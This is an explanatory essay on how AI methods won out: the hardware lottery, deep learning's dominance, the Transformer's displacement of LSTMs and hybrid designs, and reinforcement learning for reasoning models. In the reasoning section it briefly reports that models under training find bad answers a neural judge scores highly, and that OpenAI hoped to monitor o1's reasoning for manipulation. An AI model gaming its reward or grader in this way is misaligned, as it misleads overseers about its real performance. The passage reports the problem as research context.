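Hooker considers the delay in recognising neural networks perhaps the clearest example of a hardware lottery. An earlier example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a programmable computer designed in 1837. Babbage never built it, partly because no one could make the parts precisely enough, and people had to rediscover its main ideas a century later.

In Hooker's account, hardware also held back neural networks. Backpropagation and the convolutional network existed by 1989, but the processors of the time handled instructions one after another and fetched data through a single channel. This design suited most programs but was very slow at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of a neural network's computation.

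Parallel computers existed in the 1980s, but many were designed for logic programming. The maker of one of them, the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its DARPA money ran out. Chips made for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for their development, and LeCun noted in 1998 that ordinary computers improved so quickly that they soon made such chips obsolete. Video games then created a mass market for graphics chips (GPUs), which happened to suit neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two cores and four GPUs.

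Hooker argues that software also favoured symbolic AI, because neural networks were awkward to write in Lisp and Prolog, the usual languages of symbolic AI. LeCun's experience only partly supports this. He and Léon Bottou wrote a neural network simulator that they controlled in Lisp, and the 1989 network ran on it. But LeCun spent so long programming the simulator in Toronto that Hinton thought he was doing nothing.

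One could object that running well on cheap hardware is itself a merit. LeCun and colleagues counted speed and memory as part of a method's performance, and a bank buying a cheque reader would do the same, since a method is useless to a buyer if nobody can afford the machine it needs.

The objection is right about which methods people should have used at the time, but Hooker's concern is which methods to explore. A method that performs poorly on current hardware may do well on later hardware, and researchers who treat the poor result as final will stop working on it, as most did with neural networks. Her more recent example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and specialised AI chips, which engineers have tuned for multiplying tables of numbers. Developing a new chip takes two to three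 years and costs $30 million to $80 million, so few companies would build one for an unproven idea.

Hooker's argument explains the timing of the shift better than its outcome. Ordinary processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, and Google's cat project shows that a large network could be trained without GPUs, at great expense. GPUs therefore probably brought the shift forward by some years. Hooker names methods that current hardware puts at a disadvantage, but she does not show that any of them would have beaten deep learning on ImageNet if chips had been different.

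### One method for almost everything

In Koch and Peterson's count of AI papers from 1993 to 2018, papers on support vector machines increased in the mid-1990s, followed by papers on a family of flexible probability models in the 2000s. From 2013, papers on deep learning surged while the numbers for other methods stayed roughly flat. Because the field was growing exponentially, the other methods' share of papers shrank.

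In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) chart a longer contest, between neural networks and symbolic AI. They searched an index of scientific publications for terms associated with each side, found 106,278 papers on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic methods, and compared how many from each set were cited over time. They also mapped the 100 authors cited most in papers that mention "artificial intelligence", linking those who were often cited together. The map splits into two tight clusters, which supports their account of two communities with separate traditions. But neither set of search terms includes support vector machines, so the charts leave out the method that displaced neural networks in the 1990s, when symbolic AI was itself in decline.

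Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", comparing it to a farm that grows a single crop, which can be very productive but gives up diversity. They think benchmarks encouraged this, because the safest way to publish was to take the method with the best score and improve it slightly. Large companies had the data and computers that deep learning needed, and more of both reliably produced better scores. A scientist at Apple called this "the path of least resistance". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of AI evaluation, makes the same argument and adds that current tests suit deep learning better than its rivals.

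Dotan and Milli describe how a lead of this kind reinforces itself. Suppose that method A is better with few examples and method B with many. If B wins a famous contest with a large dataset, researchers build more large datasets, and companies supply software and chips for B. Later comparisons take place under conditions that favour B. They argue that ImageNet had this effect, so the contest changed how researchers judged methods as well as which one they preferred. They add that the new conditions favour organisations with a lot of data and computing power, and do some harm to privacy and the environment.

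Benchmarks alone can't explain the monoculture. Researchers had ranked methods by accuracy for about 25 years before 2012, and many methods flourished during that time. Koch and Peterson themselves say that limited data and computing power had kept these methods reasonably competitive with one another. Then deep learning improved much more than the others as data and compute grew. Many users also had large datasets by then, so testing on them was not simply a bias towards deep learning.

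"Deep learning" is also a broad label that covers importantly different networks for images, speech and text, and Koch and Peterson acknowledge that researchers explored new designs between 2012 and 2017. Older methods have survived better outside AI. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, remains firmly established in medicine. But *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that work using deep learning and AI has grown faster than total scientific output in all four broad areas of science since 2015, while the standard forms of regression have stagnated or grown more slowly than science as a whole.

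## How the Transformer replaced recurrent networks, 2017–2026

In the mid-2010s, the usual neural network for text was recurrent. It read a sentence one step at a time and carried a memory forward. The best-known kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. In 2017, researchers at Google published the Transformer, which had no such memory. It first beat recurrent networks at machine translation and then replaced them in language models.

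Researchers can study this shift more directly than the earlier ones, because they can still train both designs on the same data with the same chips. They have also built new recurrent networks without the LSTM's main weakness. These networks help show whether the Transformer won because of attention, its central mechanism, or because it suited parallel hardware.

### How an LSTM reads a sentence

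Both kinds of network learn by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. In "The cat chasing mice was hungry", a network needs information about "cat" to predict "was" rather than "were", although "mice" is nearer to the verb.

An LSTM stores such information in a list of numbers called the cell state, c. At each token t it updates every number in the list:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

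Here g is new information from the current token, and f and i are "gates" with values between 0 and 1. The forget gate, f, sets how much of the old memory remains, and the input gate, i, sets how much of the new information enters. If f stays close to 1 from "cat" to "mice", the network retains the information that the subject is singular. The corrections that backpropagation sends back through the sentence also persist, whereas in older recurrent networks they tended to shrink at every step. A third gate selects which parts of the memory go into the output, hₜ, which the network uses to predict the next token.

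The gates at each token depend on the previous output, hₜ₋₁. The network therefore can't compute the gates for "mice" until it has finished processing "chasing", and a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps. A chip can process many texts in parallel, but each text still takes the same number of steps.

### How a Transformer reads the same sentence

A Transformer gives each token three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query represents the information needed at that position, the key represents the kind of information a token offers, and the value is the information itself. To process position t, the network compares its query, qₜ, with the key kₛ of every token s up to that point. It turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

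outputₜ = sum of aₜₛvₛ, where aₜₛ is proportional to exp(qₜ·kₛ/√d)

The number d is the length of the lists, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores moderate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at "mice" the scores are 3 for "cat", 0 for "chasing" and 1 for "mice" itself. Their exponentials are 20.1, 1 and 2.7, so the weights are about 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. If the value is +1 for a singular noun, −1 for a plural noun and 0 for a verb, the output is 0.84 − 0.11 = 0.73, which favours "was". Attention does not depend on word order, so the network also receives each token's position.

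Within a Transformer layer, no position has to wait for an earlier position's attention output. The whole text is available during training, so a chip can process all the positions in a layer at once, as long as it hides later tokens from each position. The layers still run in order, but there are usually only dozens of them, while a text can have thousands of tokens. A trained model, however, must generate new text one token at a time.

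However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Each time the network applies attention, a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and one of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. While writing, the model must also store the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which grows with each token.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers often compare two training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an LSTM needs 800 units of compute to reach some target and a Transformer needs 100, the gain is 8. The gain can vary with the target. If a harder target takes the LSTM 30,000 units and the Transformer 1,000, the gain is 30.

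*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025, since revised) measured how this gain changes with scale. Its measure of performance is loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200, and a loss of 4.4 to about 1 in 80. No model can reach zero loss because text is partly unpredictable, and the study estimates the minimum at about 1.9.

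They began with ablations, experiments that change one part of a system at a time. Starting from a Transformer with 3.6 million weights, they swapped modern parts for older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern part and the alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (the curve that shapes each unit's output) | 1.17 |
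| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position information | 1.44 |
| Rescaling signals before each attention step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of a simpler optimizer, SGD | 1.67 |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

If these gains multiplied, reverting four parts at once to an early Transformer recipe would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the measured reduction was a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in the original Model T. The test would therefore exaggerate how much engines have improved.

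They then trained LSTMs and Transformers with roughly 1.6 million to 29 million weights, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The final runs took three days on eight graphics processors. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

The Transformer's compute gain over the LSTM grows as the target loss falls because their fitted curves have different exponents. The Transformer's loss above the floor of 1.9 is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093, and the LSTM's to compute raised to the power −0.067. The compute needed to reach a given distance from the floor is therefore proportional to that distance raised to the power −1/0.093, or about −10.8, for the Transformer and −1/0.067, or about −14.9, for the LSTM. Going from 3.4 above the floor to 2.5 above it multiplies the gain by (3.4/2.5)^4.2,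 or about 3.6, which raises it from 7.9 to about 29. The early and modern Transformer recipes had nearly the same exponent (−0.089 and −0.093), so the later refinements helped by about the same factor at every size tested.

Earlier studies had mixed results on whether the choice of network affects these exponents. According to Gundlach and colleagues, some found little difference between designs, but a 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

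### From small models to 2023

Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77. Extending them to 2023, and adding estimates for other changes, gives a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM. This total has three parts:

- The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A better division of compute between model size and training text contributed 3.7.
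- All the other changes in the estimate contributed about 2.6.

The second change corrected advice that OpenAI researchers had published in 2020. That advice implied that a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model about 29 times larger on about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, so roughly tenfold each in this case.

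Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues used logarithms to work out each one's share. The first two together account for

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 7.17 / 8.12 = 88%

of the total, and the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% by itself. It's unclear how many developers had followed the 2020 advice, so the factor of 3.7 may not describe what most of them gained.

The best-known earlier estimate is much higher. Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published language models in 2024 and concluded that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, with a factor of 60 coming from the Transformer. As Gundlach and colleagues report, Whitfill argued in 2025 that this kind of analysis suffers from selection bias, because the models that used more compute also tended to be more efficient. Correcting for this bias might cut the estimate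 by about a factor of ten. Sanderson and colleagues suggested that the Transformer's benefit depends on scale and put it at a factor of 20 to 50 for training runs of around 10¹⁹ operations.

Gundlach and colleagues' total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues'. The difference might come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small improvements, or an error in the extrapolation. The largest Transformers in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, while the 2023 figure assumes 1.3 × 10²², about 65,000 times as many. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves are fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. The 29-fold gain is therefore much better supported than the 352-fold one.

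The LSTM was also plain, with a single layer. Two layers did worse at every size tested, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs. They trained on 128-token passages but, following an older recipe, sent corrections back through only 32 tokens in the LSTM. The Transformer could learn from the whole passage, which may have given it an advantage.

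The choice of baseline also affects how fast the field appears to improve. If developers keep training the same efficient kind of Transformer with more compute each year, its compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays the same when measured against ordinary Transformers.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Soon after 2017, researchers began looking for replacements for attention that needed less computation. Gwern, an independent writer who keeps a long bibliography of these attempts, concluded in mid-2023 that none had displaced the standard Transformer in more than a few niches. Later that year, a recurrent design called Mamba drew wide interest.

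Mamba belongs to a family of designs that also includes linear attention. They keep the queries, keys and values but replace the growing cache with a table of fixed size, S:

Sₜ = γₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ and outputₜ = Sₜqₜ

Each token adds its value to the table in a pattern set by its key, and older entries fade at a rate set by γ, a number between 0 and 1. A query then retrieves the values whose keys resemble it. Gated DeltaNet, a more elaborate version, first removes what the table holds under a similar key, so the new value replaces the old one.

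Like the LSTM, these designs carry a memory from token to token. But γ, v and k at each token do not depend on the memory, so a chip can work them all out in advance and combine steps in any grouping. To see why, write one step as s₁ = a₁s₀ + b₁ and the next as s₂ = a₂s₁ + b₂. Together they give

s₂ = (a₂a₁)s₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂),

which has the same form as a single step. One part of the chip can combine steps 1 and 2 while another combines steps 3 and 4, and so on. For 1,024 tokens, ten rounds of pairing give the final memory, and about as many again recover the memories in between. An LSTM does not allow this shortcut, because its gates depend on the previous output.

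In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with the xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM that also trains in parallel. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion weights. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than a Transformer modelled on Meta's Llama 2 at every level of compute they tested. They attribute this to the xLSTM's memory, which takes less compute than attention and so leaves more for a larger network.

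This comparison is far larger than Gundlach and colleagues', but its authors include Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, and several work at NXAI, a company that develops the xLSTM. Both designs used a training recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM model. Tuning the recipe for the Transformer might have narrowed the gap, as with the optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested. Loss is also an average over all tokens, so it can hide a weakness that affects only a few of them.

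### What a fixed memory cannot hold

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) found such a weakness in recurrent networks by giving small networks lists of bits and asking for one particular entry. The Transformer answered almost perfectly, but a purely recurrent network built from Gated DeltaNet was right only 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing would give 50%. The recurrent network's memory is a table of fixed size, which can't store an unlimited list exactly. On a different task that required following a long series of changes to a program's variables, the recurrent network was nearly perfect, while the Transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the series grew.

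A hybrid with both kinds of layer could do both tasks. It could also combine them by tracking changes to a position and then looking up the entry there, which neither of the other models could do reliably.

Merrill and colleagues also trained the three designs under matched conditions, in seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion weights. In the hybrid, one layer in four used attention. The designs did not differ measurably in how fast they improved with scale, unlike in the comparison with the old LSTM. However, the hybrid learned more from each token. The researchers projected that a Transformer would need 1.3 times as much text as the hybrid at 1 billion weights and 1.9 times as much at 70 billion. The purely recurrent network would need more text than the Transformer at 1 billion weights, but less at larger sizes.

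A hybrid with 7 billion weights needed 49% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3, an existing Transformer of about the same size, to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On a test of finding information in texts of about 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9 when both used the same method of adapting to long texts. However, three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers already limited attention to a sliding window of recent tokens, so these results don't show how the hybrid compares with a Transformer that attends to the whole text in every layer.

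*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared smaller models: a Transformer with full attention in every layer and six hybrids in which half the layers used either sliding windows or a recurrent memory. All had almost the same loss. Some hybrids learned more slowly on long texts but caught up with enough training. So it is safer to say that hybrids match Transformers than that they beat them.

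Qiao and colleagues also limited how far back each kind of layer could reach in a trained model. Limiting the recurrent or windowed layers to about 2,000 tokens changed little, but doing the same to the full-attention layers sharply worsened predictions on long texts. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the recurrent layers still contribute to long-range lookup by helping to build the query that the attention layers use. But a mathematical result in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) suggests that they are a poor substitute for full attention, because even exponentially more linear-attention layers make up for very few missing full-attention layers.

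### Hybrids in large models

Developers have adopted hybrids but not purely recurrent models. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) surveys Mamba and other attention-free designs, all of which have had fewer than 15 billion weights. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists hybrids from Alibaba, Nvidia, IBM and the Chinese company Moonshot. Seven hybrids examined in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) typically keep full attention in about a quarter of their layers. These sources cover only models with published designs, which excludes the strongest proprietary ones.

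Moonshot tested the idea on a model with 48 billion weights before using it at scale. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that this hybrid beat a full-attention model trained with the same recipe. The hybrid also needed up to 75% less memory for its cache and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a hybrid model with 2.8 trillion weights. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention and 24 use full attention (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). Moonshot reports that K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor (Kimi, 2026), but this figure also includes the effects of other changes to the network, the data and the training recipe. In K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November, the 24 full-attention layers instead attend to at most 2,048 earlier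 tokens per query, selected by a learned index.

This suggests that a leading open model does not need attention to every earlier token, though it still has, and may need, a way to look up individual tokens anywhere in the text.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax instead moved away from linear attention. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, mixed linear and full attention, but M2 used full attention in all 62 layers. MiniMax explained the choice in October 2025.

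Haohai Sun, who led the initial training of M2, explained the choice in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combined several pieces of information. The team devised tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed them, but could not tell whether the tests would still predict real performance in larger models, or what other weaknesses they had missed.

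The other reasons concerned software. Linear attention was more sensitive to the low-precision arithmetic that developers use to save memory. It also lacked good support for reusing earlier computation when many requests begin with the same text, and for a common technique in which a model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them. Sun thought all these problems could be solved. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka also regards them as limits of current implementations, not of the method.

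*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives test results for a sliding-window hybrid that the company also rejected. The first four rows below come from tests after the initial training, and the last three from tests after further training on example tasks.

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
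| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into English using reference material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The hybrid did about as well on short texts and much worse on some long ones, so a developer who relied on short tests would have missed the problem. But these results are weak evidence against hybrids in general. MiniMax had converted a model already partly trained with full attention, and Sun says the attention patterns used for long-range lookup form early and are hard to change afterwards. A model trained as a hybrid from the start might not have this problem. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on another Chinese model, reports that a windowed hybrid matched or beat full attention once each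 layer could learn to give every token little weight.

After a short period using full attention, MiniMax announced in 2026 that its next model, M3, would use a new sparse attention method, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

### Parallel hardware and the Transformer's lead

Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations rather than hours, so their 7.9-fold and 29-fold gains leave out the time a parallel chip sits idle because an LSTM must finish each step before starting the next. The Transformer would have had an advantage even if both designs had performed operations at the same speed, and in practice its advantage was larger.

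Parallel chips also let developers train Transformers at the scale where Transformers had the largest advantage over recurrent networks. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms, including the Transformer, brought only about a 20-fold gain. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have brought a 32-fold gain over the same period. Researchers limited to runs this small would have had much less reason to abandon the LSTM.

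Recurrence itself was probably not why the LSTM lost to the Transformer. Newer recurrent networks come close to the Transformer on average loss or beat it. Merrill and colleagues trace the kind of gate that makes parallel training possible to a 2017 paper, so the idea is as old as the Transformer. But the recurrent networks that rival Transformers came years later, and their designs borrow from the Transformer. The xLSTM, for example, alternates its memory layers with ordinary feed-forward layers, as a Transformer does with its attention layers.

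By then, developers had spent years fitting their software to full attention, which put newer architectures at a disadvantage in a software version of Hooker's hardware lottery. This delayed linear attention but did not keep it out of large models. Moonshot itself wrote the missing code for reusing earlier computation and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

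## How reinforcement learning was added to language models, 2024–2026

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. It was the main approach at Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016. A later program, AlphaZero, beat specialised chess programs without studying human games. Language models instead learned by imitating text that people had written. Once language models became dominant, DeepMind's approach appeared to have lost, according to the newsletter Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026). In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. Within a year, most leading developers were doing something similar.

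### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training starts from a base model, which has already learned to predict text by training on a huge amount of it (a stage called pretraining). The developer also needs questions whose answers a program can check.

1. The model writes several solutions to the same question. It picks each token partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
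3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group. It then adjusts the weights so that better-than-average solutions become more likely and the others less likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its algorithm gives each solution a relative reward, A, calculated from its own reward, r:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

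Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, and the model writes four solutions.

| Solution | Answer | Reward | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 33 and 20, subtracts the 6 numbers counted twice | 47 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Adds 33 and 20 | 53 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Adds 33 and 20, subtracts 5 | 48 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Counts only the multiples of 3 | 33 | 0 | −0.58 |

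The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Backpropagation then makes every token of the correct solution a little more likely, including the step that subtracts the 6, and makes the tokens of the other three less likely. A correct solution has a larger effect when it is rare. If three of the four had been right, each of those three would have received a relative reward of +0.58 instead of +1.73. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every relative reward would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

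The program checks only the answer, so it also rewards lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the method still favours sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning produces right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. The effect weakens as that difference shrinks.

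### From o1 to current models

The first results were on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, and Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and from DeepSeek.

| Model | AIME 2024, one try per problem | Codeforces, share of human competitors beaten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI's earlier model) | 9% | 11% |
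| o1 | 74% | 89% |
| DeepSeek's base model | 16% | not given |
| R1-Zero (base model plus reinforcement learning) | 78% | 80% |
| R1 (several further stages) | 80% | 96% |

Leading models have since largely solved tests at this level, so high scores no longer distinguish them from one another. In summer 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a much harder contest. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the time models could spend reasoning about mathematics had grown from a tenth of a minute to around 100 minutes in about a year.

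DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero allow a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's for o1, because they cover the same base model before and after training, while OpenAI has not said exactly what o1 started from. In each of 10,400 training rounds, DeepSeek sampled 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. DeepSeek did not show the model how to reason, but its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. The solutions also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so to make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples.

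R1 appeared in January 2025, four months after the first version of o1. OpenAI followed with o3, which was trained to reason with ten times as much compute as o1. Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft released reasoning models in the first half of 2025. By 2026, according to the publication Transformer, training with checkable rewards accounted for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and operating a computer.

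### What decided it

The gains were large enough to persuade competitors, and several reproduced them, which is good evidence of merit. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 10 times as much pretraining compute to match o1, with a range from 1 to 100 times. Epoch thought this was plausibly a bigger gain than the Transformer's on the same tests. That ranking is uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues measured a 29-fold gain for the Transformer even in small models, though they measured loss rather than test scores.

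The estimate is also not a matched comparison, because a reasoning model costs more each time somebody uses it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasoned at length, and Epoch AI attributed roughly half of its gain to this extra writing and half to the training. The choice of tests favored reasoning models too. Benchmarks mostly consist of questions with checkable answers, the kind developers can use for reasoning training. On a creative writing test and a test of guessing where a photograph was taken, reasoning models were barely better than other models.

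Automatic checking was probably the most important condition. In the speech contests of the 1980s, an automatic score determined which team got the grant, while in reasoning training such a score is used to adjust the model itself, millions of times. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as the judge because a model under training tends to find bad answers that the judge scores highly. A simple program is harder to exploit in this way, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that it costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same score. But it only works for tasks with a definite right answer, and DeepSeek acknowledged that nobody had a reliable checker for tasks such as writing.

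Hardware made the change easy but did not prompt it. Reasoning training ran on the graphics processors that companies already used for language models. It was also cheap at first. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) put the reinforcement learning for R1 at about $1 million, or 20 percent of the cost of pretraining its base model. The share was below 0.01 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, though that model had also learned from solutions written by o3-mini. The low cost depended on already having a strong base model, so earlier spending mattered more than new spending.

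The early gains from reinforcement learning were affordable because companies started with so little of it, but the low price did not last. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's results to compare adding reinforcement learning with adding compute per answer. Matching the benefit of 100 times more compute per answer typically takes 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. Even a hundredfold increase would have made R1's reasoning training 20 times as expensive as its pretraining.

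Some observers think companies turned to reinforcement learning because pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that OpenAI increased pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then tenfold more for GPT-4.5, which it quietly retired. For GPT-5, the company used less total training compute and focused on the later stages of training, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, five months after o1, so its reception cannot have prompted the work on o1, but it may help explain why OpenAI then expanded reasoning training so quickly.

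Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI saw disappointing results much earlier. The Taiwanese news site cnyes, relaying a TechCrunch report, dates the company's breakthrough to 2023, when researchers combined a language model with reinforcement learning and extra computing time per question. OpenAI then set up a team to pursue this approach. The public record starts about a year after that important decision. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, citing "competitive advantage" among other reasons, though the company hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation.

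Historians have no contract reports or interviews about o1 comparable to those Olazaran used for the perceptron. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what other methods it tried, what the research cost, or what its managers expected. Outsiders could use DeepSeek's paper to check that the method works, but not to learn why OpenAI chose it.

### New abilities or old ones?

A base model that gets a problem right once in a hundred tries already has some ability to solve it, and reasoning training might only make it succeed more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many tries at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any try succeeded.

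If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a base model has a 1 percent chance of solving each problem on any independent try, it will solve about 1 percent of the problems with one try and 92 percent with 256. A trained model that always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the rest would be far ahead of the base model with one try but far behind with 256.

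Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one try, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at 128 tries. The base models could also solve almost every problem that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes existing ability more reliable but narrows its range. Training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one did widen the range.

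Wen, Liu and colleagues objected that a base model given many tries can reach the right answer by luck. They used another language model to judge the written reasoning and counted a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a trained model beat its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024. The result depends on how accurately the judge model assesses mathematical reasoning, although they checked some of its decisions by hand. Luck also can't explain everything, because Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes a full set of tests is nearly impossible. They also read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

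Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new capability. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a five-step problem in which the base model gets each step right 30 percent of the time, so it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. If training raises accuracy on each step to 70 percent, the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. In their experiments, they trained models only on single steps of invented kinds of algebra, and the models improved on problems with two to five steps. They call this kind of improvement a new capability because the base model in the example would usually fail 128 times in a row. But with 1,024 tries, that base model would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so Yue and colleagues could call the same change an amplification.

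The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from an experiment where the researchers knew all of the model's training data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small Transformer to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce long strings to a single letter, rewarding only properly formatted solutions that ended in the right letter. Solutions were limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

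The model learned to combine rules, for instance by turning "bae" directly into "a", a step it had never been shown. After training, it reliably solved problems within 16 tries that the base model rarely solved in 1,024. The base model had not solved any of the 32 hardest. Training the model to imitate its own successful solutions produced faster improvement at first, but then progress stalled. Imitation copied the invalid steps in those solutions along with the valid ones, whereas reinforcement learning also made the steps common in failed solutions less likely.

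This shows that reinforcement learning can build procedures that were practically absent before. But the length limit exaggerates the contrast, because the base model had already learned every rule and mainly lacked the space to apply them one by one. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that the new procedures depended on how the base model had been trained on the rules. The researchers had similar success using an existing language model with 4 billion weights to simplify logical circuits.

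In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the base model. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it can perform the steps but rarely combines them, training may teach the combination. If it can't perform the steps, it needs other data first. In tests on three small models, some that could reliably perform every step still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. Giving them a modest number of combined solutions first made reinforcement learning work.

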